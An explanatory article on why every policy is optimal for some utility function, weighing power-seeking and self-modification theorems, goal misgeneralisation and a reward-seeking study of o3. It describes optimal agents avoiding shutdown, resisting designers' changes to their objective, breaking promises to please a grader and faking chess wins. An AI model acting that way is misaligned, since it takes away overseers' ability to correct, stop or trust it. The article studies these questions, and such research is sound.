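# Why every policy is optimal for some utility function, and what that does to claims about learned objectives

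## Policies, rewards and learned objectives

A utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent supposedly cares about, which may be states of the world, outcomes, or whole courses of events. Economists and AI researchers describe an agent as maximising such a function when it does whatever scores highest on average, out of everything it could do. For any behaviour, a person can write down some utility function that the behaviour maximises, so saying only that a system maximises a utility function does not narrow down what the system will do.

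The fact that every policy is optimal for some utility function bears on a dispute about reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which a program scores a system's actions with numbers, called rewards, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more common. The finished system need not pursue the reward, though it is easy to assume that it does. Some people accept this but still want to use mathematical results about perfectly optimal agents to predict the system's behaviour, so they suppose that it maximises an objective of its own that it learned in training. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "an objective of its own" means.

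### Decisions, policies and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the ways the world may be), a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action, and the discount rate sets how much later steps count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

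A reward function assigns a number to each step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) lets that number depend only on the agent's current state. It also treats the reward function separately from the rest of the process, in order to study what happens in a fixed environment as the reward varies. The same separation is useful when nobody knows which objective a system has.

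A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for every situation a system may meet, including situations it never reaches. Following a policy from a starting state s₀ produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of rewards of 1 per step adds up to 10. If the stream starts one step later, it adds up to 9.

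If a policy's return depends on chance, its expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In a finite process, every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and many have several. For example, if every state has reward 0, all policies have the same return, so all are optimal. Calling a policy uniquely optimal is a much stronger claim, because it means that every other policy does worse.

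*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses a more general setup. The agent receives observations instead of seeing the state of the world directly, and its policy depends on the full history of observations and actions so far. The utility function assigns a single score to a trajectory, meaning a complete run from beginning to end, whereas Turner and colleagues score each state along the trajectory and add up the scores.

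More kinds of behaviour can be uniquely optimal under a utility function over histories than under a reward function over states. Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step an agent can stay where it is or cross to the other. If reward depends only on the room, then either one room is better and the agent should go there and stay, or the rooms are equally good and every policy ties. No such reward function makes it uniquely optimal to go back and forth for ever. A utility function over histories can do so by assigning 1 to the history in which the agent crosses at every step and 0 to all others.

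### What training selects

A neural network computes its actions from a large set of numerical parameters. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program repeatedly lets the network act, records the rewards, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. The rewards determine which way the parameters move, but the procedure does not require the trained network to represent reward or to choose actions by predicting it. The network continues to act after training stops, when it no longer receives any reward.

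Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded that agents trained with reward will generally not pursue reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it does not single out reward optimizers, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that reach the goal and agents that reach red objects just as much as agents that care about the reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that chiefly pursue it. This shows that being selected for X does not imply pursuing X, though a particular agent selected for X may still pursue it.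 Turner later restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment.

In some cases the conclusion looks at least partly true. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 language model from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. They trained copies of a snapshot on invented documents. In one version, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the two preferences are swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.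 A model that followed the leadership's preference would have broken the promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty.

So the late snapshot responded to what it believed the grader rewards, and more strongly than the early one. This does not show that reward is its objective. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model internally represents whatever scores it and is guided by its beliefs about that scorer's preferences. This definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. Training can therefore produce a system that seeks reward, but the fact that a system was trained on reward does not show that it seeks reward.

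### Four terms for objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary used in most discussion of what else a system might pursue. It starts by defining an optimizer strictly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search through anything, although the person who designed it was one.

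The training process is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among systems is the **base objective**. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return, often called the "training reward".

The system that training finds may itself be an optimizer, such as a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one whose predicted result scores best. Such a system is called a **mesa-optimizer** (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as *meta* is for "above"), and the criterion it uses in its internal search is its **mesa-objective**. The mesa-objective comes from training rather than from a programmer, and it need not match the base objective. The paper uses humans as an example. Evolution selected for inclusive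 genetic fitness, but the brains it produced search for ways to get other things, and people sometimes have no children as a result.

The fourth term is the **behavioural objective**, the objective that a system appears to pursue, judging from its behaviour alone. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's observed behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues allow that arguably every system has a behavioural objective, even a brick. By contrast, a system has a mesa-objective only if it performs internal search, though they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

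The everyday phrase "learned objective" does not distinguish between these last two terms. Someone who says that a system "learned to want red things" may be making a claim about the computation inside it, or may only be summarising what it does. The claim about the computation can be false even when the summary is accurate.

### Red doors

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how the base objective and the mesa-objective can differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes, and all the doors in the training mazes are red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Another objective, which gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, produces the same scores on the training mazes, so those scores cannot distinguish the two objectives.

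Suppose the trained agent is now in mazes where the doors are blue and the red objects are not doors. If it heads for the blue doors, it has generalised on the base objective. It may instead steer competently to the red objects, in which case its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but its objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer that does this pseudo-aligned. However, the example does not establish that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because a network with no internal search, only a well-tuned tendency to move towards red, could take exactly the same route.

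The match between two objectives in training does not even have to be perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contains a proof that if situations in which a proxy goal and the true goal diverge are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can still be approximately optimal for expected reward. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* goes on to propose a different training objective, which minimises the worst-case shortfall and provably resists the problem.)

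Experiments have produced agents similar to the red-door agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it had followed colour rather than shape. In a second experiment, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the rewarded coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

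Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape. Twelve were trained on a single goal and the other 96 on two goals in sequence. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Preferences learned in the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. The last training reward is therefore a poor guide to what these agents pursue, because their choices depend on which features the network learns easily and on what it learned earlier.

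Still, the choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. This is a reason to take claims about learned objectives seriously. Unlike a utility function written afterwards to fit whatever the agent did, a compact description of what an agent favours can predict what it does in situations it wasn't trained on.

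### An agent with four endings

The theorems are easier to reason about in a much smaller environment than a maze. The agent starts in a state with two actions. It can switch off, which leads to ending O, or continue to a junction, where it chooses ending A, B or C. Once it reaches an ending, it stays there forever. Only endings give reward, and every action has a fixed result.

```
start ── switch off ──> O
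  │
  └───── continue ────> junction ──> A, B or C
```

The agent has six deterministic policies, since it has two options at the start and three at the junction. Under three of them, the agent switches off immediately, so they differ only in what it would do at the junction, which it never reaches. We therefore only need to compare the four endings to compare the policies' returns.

The agent reaches O after one step and the other endings after two, so the return from switching off is γR(O)/(1 − γ), while the return from ending A is γ²R(A)/(1 − γ). Switching off beats A exactly when R(O) is greater than γR(A). Suppose R(O) is 1 and R(A) is 1.05. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 9 for switching off and about 8.5 for A, so an agent choosing between the two should switch off, even though A has the higher reward. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 99 and about 103, so the agent should continue to A.

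O's advantage comes only from the layout, and it disappears as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues treat this limit separately. At γ = 1, optimal policies maximize long-run average reward, so rewards collected on the way to an ending don't matter. The rest of the example uses this limit, where an optimal policy leads to an ending with the highest reward. Switching off is therefore optimal exactly when no other ending has a higher reward than O.

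Suppose someone trains a system in this environment and grants that it may not pursue the training reward. They claim instead that it maximises a learned objective, so a theorem about optimal policies bears on whether it will switch off. Does this claim rule out any behaviour? If it does so only when the permitted objectives are limited, does the remaining set of objectives still satisfy the theorem's premises?

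## Stating the argument: putting the learned objective in place of the training reward

An optimal-agent theorem describes what policies do when they are optimal for some class of objectives. Applying one requires checking that the objective belongs to the class, that the environment meets the theorem's assumptions, and that the policy is optimal. The policy's origin does not matter, so the same theorem can apply to a trained network and to a hand-written program. One such theorem concerns whether an optimal agent avoids shutdown, and another concerns whether it keeps its objective when it could change it.

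### Most reward functions favour staying on

Money, resources and continued existence help with many goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will therefore tend to pursue the same few things. Power is often proposed as one of them, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power-seeking has been central to recent worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Turner and colleagues proved a version of the thesis for optimal policies.

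Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to finite Markov decision processes in which the agent always sees the current state. They prove that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, if there are several places where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of those places, optimal policies for most reward functions end up somewhere else. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, which makes it one of these places, so optimal policies for most reward functions avoid it.

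"Most" here refers to all the ways of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of these shuffled versions favour going elsewhere as favour shutdown.

Suppose the endings O, A, B and C in the four-ending environment all have different rewards. There are 24 possible orders of these rewards. In the limit, switching off is optimal only if O has the highest reward, which is true in 6 of these orders. In the other 18, A, B or C has the highest reward, so continuing is optimal.

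The proof takes each order in which O comes first and swaps the rewards of O and A, so that A comes first. This turns each of the 6 orders where switching off is optimal into a different one where continuing is optimal, so continuing must be optimal in at least as many orders as switching off. Swapping O with B or with C gives 12 more, so continuing is optimal in 18 of the 24 orders. With 99 other endings instead of three, switching off would be optimal in only one order out of every hundred.

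(Strictly, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards of all the states, and this environment has six, counting the start and the junction. Six different numbers have 720 arrangements. Rewards at the start and the junction make no difference in the limit, so continuing is optimal in 540 of them, which is still three quarters.)

The count depends on taking the limit. If the endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the other two states have reward 0, and γ is 0.4, the rewards of A, B and C count for only 0.4 times as much as O's, because the agent reaches them one step later. Switching off is then optimal unless O has the lowest reward of the four, so the count reverses, with 18 of 24 orders in favour of switching off. Turner and colleagues have a result that holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options behind one action to contain an exact copy of the options behind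 the other, including the timing. This environment doesn't meet that condition.

The "power" in the paper's title is a second measure. Roughly, a state's power is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, O has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has 3/4, the average of the best of three. Continuing is therefore power-seeking as well as optimal more often. But Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) and yet is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

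None of this predicts what a particular agent will do. If a designer gives O a reward of 5 and the other endings 1, an optimal agent switches off, and the theorem is still true because three of the four ways to place the 5 favour continuing. The count gives every shuffled version equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard to do.

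### When an optimal agent keeps its objective

Turner and colleagues hold the agent's objective fixed, but an agent that could edit its own program might change its objective too. It would then do worse by its original objective. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that whether this keeps an optimal agent from making the change depends on how the agent values the future.

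As in Levine's setup, the policy can depend on the full history, but here the utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each step, and the agent maximises the discounted sum. At each step it chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. No real agent could modify itself this freely, but a result that rules out harmful changes for an agent with unlimited ability to modify itself should also hold for one with less.

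Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for legal moves and for wins. The interface has a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
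- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts its own future actions as if no change to itself could affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that it will act differently after the change.

To see the difference in numbers, suppose that the agent would get 0.5 per step if it carried on playing properly. After the change it would no longer care about chess, and would get only 0.1 per step by the original standard. With γ = 0.9, these are the values from the next step on:

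| Kind of agent | Keep the chess objective | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the constant utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing this function is optimal by the hedonistic standard, because it achieves the maximum utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the switch, so it may damage itself by accident and still count as optimal. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its current utility function.

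The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the *original* utility function. The model assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation would lower the expected utility, and an optimal policy would not make that switch. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. The theorem holds only for histories that the agent actually produces.

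Some of this is close to true by definition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises its original utility, with correct predictions about itself, will score well on that utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that the utility function doesn't directly reward or punish them. It doesn't rule out cheating that leaves the utility function unchanged. A realistic agent might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

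### The objection that trained policies are not optimal

Both theorems start from an optimal policy, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the focus on optimal policies was a mistake from the start, and he and Turner argued about it online.

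Ngo asked what policy would be optimal for a human whose objective is reproductive fitness. It would presumably involve the best possible arrangement of neurons, with vast amounts of knowledge present at birth. We learn nothing from this about how people behave. Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, but he conceded that the proofs he had in mind were for methods that store a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo answered that almost no such proofs cover the methods people do use, and that an optimal policy in anything like the real world would need infinite computation. He also pointed out that he could make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, while knowing almost nothing about optimal StarCraft.

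Turner defended assuming optimality as a starting simplification, like the idealized models physicists use. He agreed that it can lead to silly predictions. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, almost every optimal policy would perform it, but a real agent might never discover it. He thought shutdown was different because people can already see that an agent can achieve most goals better if it keeps running, so a more intelligent agent should be able to see that too.

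One might accept that last step but object that it needs an agent with goals of the relevant kind. Ngo, too, doubted that trained agents would have such goals. The goals that networks learn may be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. Perhaps training easily produces agents that follow rules and hardly ever produces agents that plan for outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without resisting shutdown. Ngo also said that instrumental convergence is about how a trained agent achieves its learned goals, not how it increases its reward.

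Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding that Ngo had been right about optimal policies. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but he now took them to describe "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology" rather than what is optimal for a given reward function. An ontology here is the set of things that a system's model of the world distinguishes. For a maze agent, it might include doors and red objects, and an internal utility function would score the agent's plans in those terms.

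In May 2023 he added a similar warning to his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which he called "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in training. By then he had proved related results that do not assume optimality.

### The substitution argument

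Turner's note points to a way of keeping the theorems while granting that trained systems do not maximise their training reward. The idea is to put the learned objective where the training reward used to be:

1. The system has a learned objective, u.
2. The system's policy is optimal for u.
3. The theorem covers u.
4. Therefore, the theorem's conclusion holds of the system.

For example, suppose that training in the four-ending environment rewarded ending A, but nobody knows what the system learned to favour. According to the argument, the system still ranks the endings in some order and heads for the one at the top. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 favour continuing, so the system will probably continue. The theorem alone does not justify "probably", which also requires treating the 24 orders as about equally likely, or at least having some reason to think that training did not favour the six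 with O at the top.

The evidence for the claim that the system has a learned objective comes from experiments like the ones with coins and coloured gems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions another, in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. It is natural to describe this agent as wanting keys. Thorstad accepts that some misgeneralisation of this kind will happen, but he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he doubts that more capable ones will go wrong as badly. This disagreement is about which objectives systems will learn, and it gives us no reason to doubt that they learn any.

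The claim that the policy is optimal for u is harder to support. The best case for it is that a system can look incompetent by one objective and competent by another. The CoinRun agent, for example, was bad at getting coins but good at reaching the end of the level. If we measure a system by the objective it actually pursues, much of its apparent failure disappears. A system that searches through plans and picks the one that scores highest on u will do well by u if it considers good plans and predicts their results accurately. Everitt and colleagues suggest a further reason, that perfect rationality may be the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach.

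But only some of the failure disappears. Ngo's point about computation applies just as much to u as to the training reward, because an agent that can't compute the best way to get reward generally can't compute the best way to get keys either. People, for example, are optimal neither for reproductive fitness nor for the things they want instead. For shutdown, Turner's reply to Ngo may be enough, since an agent doesn't have to be perfect to notice that it can't collect keys after someone switches it off. That argument, though, relies on a separate judgement about what a fairly capable agent would notice, and no longer on the theorem as Turner and his colleagues proved it.

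Another difficulty is that for the policy to be optimal for u, u has to include everything that bears on the system's choices, in the right proportions, and not just one thing the system wants. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An experiment that shows an agent preferring keys to chests falls well short of establishing a function that complete.

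The claim that the theorem covers u seems the easiest to grant, because both theorems cover very large classes of objectives. Turner and colleagues allow any assignment of numbers to states. Everitt and colleagues allow any utility function over histories that has values between 0 and 1 and does not depend on self-modifications. These classes differ, so a learned objective might fall within one and outside the other. Knowing u isn't even enough to apply the result about keeping objectives, since a hedonistic agent and a realistic agent can begin with the same utility function and make opposite choices about changing it.

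People who expect AI to be dangerous can use the substitution argument to respond to the objection that a system doesn't care about its reward. They can reply, without knowing what the system learned, that it must care about something and that most things it might care about give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks theorists turned to power-seeking theorems because informal arguments for the same conclusion had failed to persuade, and a proof that applied to whatever objective training produced would be a considerable improvement on those arguments.

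The same feature appeals to people who want to prove that a system is safe. Everitt and colleagues explain that they want a result about *all* optimal policies because they want a guarantee that things cannot go wrong. An earlier result by Hibbard had shown only that there is an optimal policy that does not modify itself. If their theorem applied to a trained system, a developer who had somehow instilled a good objective could rely on the system to keep it through any number of self-modifications, without having to inspect each new version.

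The theorem holds for bad objectives too. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specify the initial utility function wrongly and later want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more, the agent may also modify itself to stop learning new values. People can therefore use the same theorem to argue for safety or for danger, depending on whether they think u is a good objective.

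Both of them need a single u that makes all three premises true: the same function must describe what the system learned, make its policy optimal, and satisfy the theorem's conditions. If nothing restricts the choice of u, the optimality premise can always be met, because any policy is optimal for a function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

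## Building a utility function for any policy

Start with a deterministic policy, which picks a single action after each history instead of giving probabilities. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action. The trivial utility function for this policy is

u(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this number as its reward at each step. The function is defined without reference to doors, coins or anything else in the environment, so the only way to find the reward after a given history is to check what the policy does there.

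### Why the policy is uniquely optimal

Suppose first that the process never ends, so there is always another action to score. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which gives a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can do better, because no step pays more than 1. Now suppose that after some history the agent takes a different action. It gets 0 for that step, and the best it can hope for afterwards is 1 at every later step. From that moment, its return is at most

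γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

This is exactly 1 less than the agent would get by following the policy. With γ = 0.9, it gets at most 9 instead of 10. The transition probabilities make no difference, since the rewards depend only on whether the agent does what the policy would do.

The four-ending environment has six deterministic policies, so it has six trivial utility functions. In an ending, the only available action is to stay, which every policy takes, so all six functions pay 1 for it. With γ = 0.9, these are the returns from the start, depending on where the agent ends up:

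| Policy used to build the function | O | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off (would choose A at the junction) | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Switch off (would choose B) | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Switch off (would choose C) | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Continue, then A | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Continue, then B | 9 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Continue, then C | 9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10 |

In every row, the ending that the policy reaches has the highest return. However, all three policies that switch off reach O, so they all get 10 under each of the first three functions. If we put the agent at the junction, the first function gives it 10 for choosing A and 9 for choosing B or C. So a policy is uniquely optimal for its trivial function in the sense that no other policy is optimal after *every* history, including histories that the policy never produces.

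### When the process can end

The proof assumed that there is always another step. Suppose instead that switching off ends the process and the agent gets no reward afterwards. For a policy that switches off, the trivial function then gives a reward of 1 for doing so, and that is the whole return. An agent that continues gets 0 for the first step, but it can then follow the policy forever from the junction onwards, for a return of γ/(1 − γ). This is more than 1 whenever γ is greater than 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 9 for staying on and 1 for switching off, so switching off is not optimal under the function that was meant to make it optimal.

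*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different function, which rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to a chosen set H. A co-author later explained online that the difference matters because the agent should get 0 on all future steps once it has taken an action that the policy would not take. If H contains only the histories that the policy can produce, an agent that should have switched off gets no reward for continuing, however well it behaves at the junction.

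A small drawback of the repair is that the function assigns 0 to every action after the first departure, so it no longer ranks the agent's actions at the junction if the agent should have switched off earlier. The three policies that switch off therefore tie after every history.

Subtracting 1 from every reward in the original function avoids both problems. Each step then gives a reward of 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it. An agent that always follows the policy gets a total of 0 whether or not the process ends, while one that departs from it gets less than 0. In a process that never ends, the subtraction lowers every return by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. In a process that can end, it removes the advantage of prolonging it to collect more reward.

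### Constant rewards

An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give every action the same reward. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who look for reward functions that explain observed behaviour, noticed this early on. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always includes constant functions. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward function is not constant.

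The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, calls constant-reward solutions "just silly". They are also weaker than the trivial utility function, because all policies tie under a constant reward, so none is uniquely optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention both kinds of solution. Their version of the trivial function applies to policies that depend only on the current state, and it allows any positive number in place of 1, as long as the number is the same in every state. Suppose a policy switches off at the start but would choose A at the junction, and the function assigns 100 to choosing A there and 1 to every other action the policy takes. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 10 if it switches off and about 98 if it continues to A, so it should break the policy at the start to reach the junction, where following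 the policy gives a higher reward.

### Policies that randomise

Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then sample one. For example, a policy might choose A half the time at the junction, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The trivial function then has no single action to reward. If it assigns 1 to each of the three, the policy is optimal, but so is every other way of choosing among them.

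No other utility function can make this policy uniquely optimal either. Its expected return from the junction is a weighted average of the returns from A, B and C, so it can't be higher than the best of the three. If the random policy is optimal, then always choosing the best of the three is optimal too. Ortega and Lee (2014) make the general point in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that expected utility is linear in the action probabilities, so there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

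The result changes if the agent is also rewarded for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are, and is the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a discounted sum in which each step contributes its reward plus λ times the entropy, where λ > 0 sets the weight on entropy. A constant reward then makes only one policy optimal, the one that gives every action the same probability. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses terms of this general kind so that constant rewards no longer explain every possible expert behaviour.

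This rules out constant rewards as a universal explanation, but it allows another. Cao and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the optimum for the reward λ log π(a|s). (This is one of many such rewards, which makes it hard to infer an objective from behaviour.) With λ = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the rewards at the junction are −1 for A and −2 for B and C. We can compare three ways of choosing:

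| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.67 | 1.58 | −0.08 |

The original policy always gets a sum of 0. Any other probabilities give a negative sum, whose size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero only when the two sets are the same. Since no step can give more than 0, an agent can't make up for a departure later, so the original policy is uniquely optimal for this reward.

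Ortega and Lee use a related objective, which penalises an agent for moving away from a prior policy. If the utility function is constant and the prior is the policy we want to explain, their formula for the optimum returns that policy. The description of the behaviour is then in the penalty instead of the utility function.

These results use a different meaning of "optimal", so they don't justify applying a theorem about ordinary expected return to a policy that randomises. Under the ordinary meaning, such a policy is optimal for some utility function but never uniquely optimal. However, if a computer program generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value, we can count that value as part of the history. The program's policy is then deterministic, and the original construction applies.

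### What people have used the construction for

Versions of the idea predate its use in AI safety. Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), a philosophy paper on how to interpret decision theory, considers whether the theory's axioms become trivial if we describe options so finely that no two choices ever share an option. Ortega and Lee observe that we can construct an optimisation problem that any given policy solves, so calling a policy "optimal" means nothing until we specify the objective.

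Leike and colleagues saw the construction as a reason for optimism. They wanted to train agents on a reward function learned from human feedback, and needed to know whether a suitable one exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy produce a history in H. Leike and colleagues call their example of such a function trivial, and warn that a reward model may lack the capacity to represent a suitable function or the data to learn it. The proof would work just as well if H contained histories in which the agent behaves terribly.

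Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated the general version later in 2018 to criticise an argument about superintelligent AI. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function must sometimes choose a strategy that is certain to do no better than another and may do worse. A system much more intelligent than us wouldn't make mistakes we could notice, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator also maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 for each movement it actually makes. If looking like a maximiser were enough to make a system dangerous, this robot would be dangerous too.

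One objection was that a robot that maximises twitching might seek resources and protect itself so that it could twitch for longer. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but the robot isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down, the function that describes its behaviour assigns maximum utility to breaking down at that moment. The objection does apply to the unrepaired trivial function when a breakdown ends all further utility, for the same reason that the function failed in the switching-off case.

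Grace (2021), discussing Shah's argument, notes that others had already observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The main replies to Shah accept this but dispute whether such utility functions are relevant. Their relevance depends on what a utility function may take into account.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the point to a bottle cap, their example of something that performs no optimisation. Its behavioural objective might be 1 if it behaves as it does and 0 otherwise, so it "optimises" behaving like a bottle cap. They say that knowing this is "neither interesting nor useful". They think a system that searches internally is more likely to have a meaningful behavioural objective, because the search selects actions by their score on a particular objective.

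### What a theorem about every utility function can exclude

Let C be a class of utility functions, and let P be a property that a policy may have, such as not switching off at the start. P must not refer to the utility function. Now suppose that:

1. Every policy is optimal for some utility function in C.
2. For every utility function in C, every optimal policy has P.

Every policy is optimal for some utility function in C by the first assumption, so every policy has P by the second. We therefore can't infer anything about what a system will do from the fact that it has P.

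The same construction gives a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents stay on for *every* utility function over histories and actions. A policy that switches off at the start is optimal for its own trivial utility function. If switching off ends the process, this holds for the repaired form of that function.

This proof needs only optimality, so even a constant reward would be enough. Unique optimality matters for theorems in which only *some* optimal policy must have P, like Hibbard's result on self-modification. A constant reward is no counterexample to such a theorem, because one of the tied policies may have P. But if only one policy is optimal, that policy must have P. So if every policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function in C, these weaker theorems do not rule out any policy either.

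Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by making a claim about most reward functions. They had to do this even though their rewards depend only on states. In the four-ending environment, any ending can have the highest reward, so an optimal agent continues under only some of the 24 possible reward orders.

The proportion of utility functions that favour continuing also depends on which class we count. The same environment has six trivial utility functions, one for each policy, and three of them favour continuing. The agent therefore continues for only half of the trivial functions, compared with three quarters of the orders of rewards. Someone who says that a trained system will *probably* continue needs a reason to count orders of rewards rather than trivial functions.

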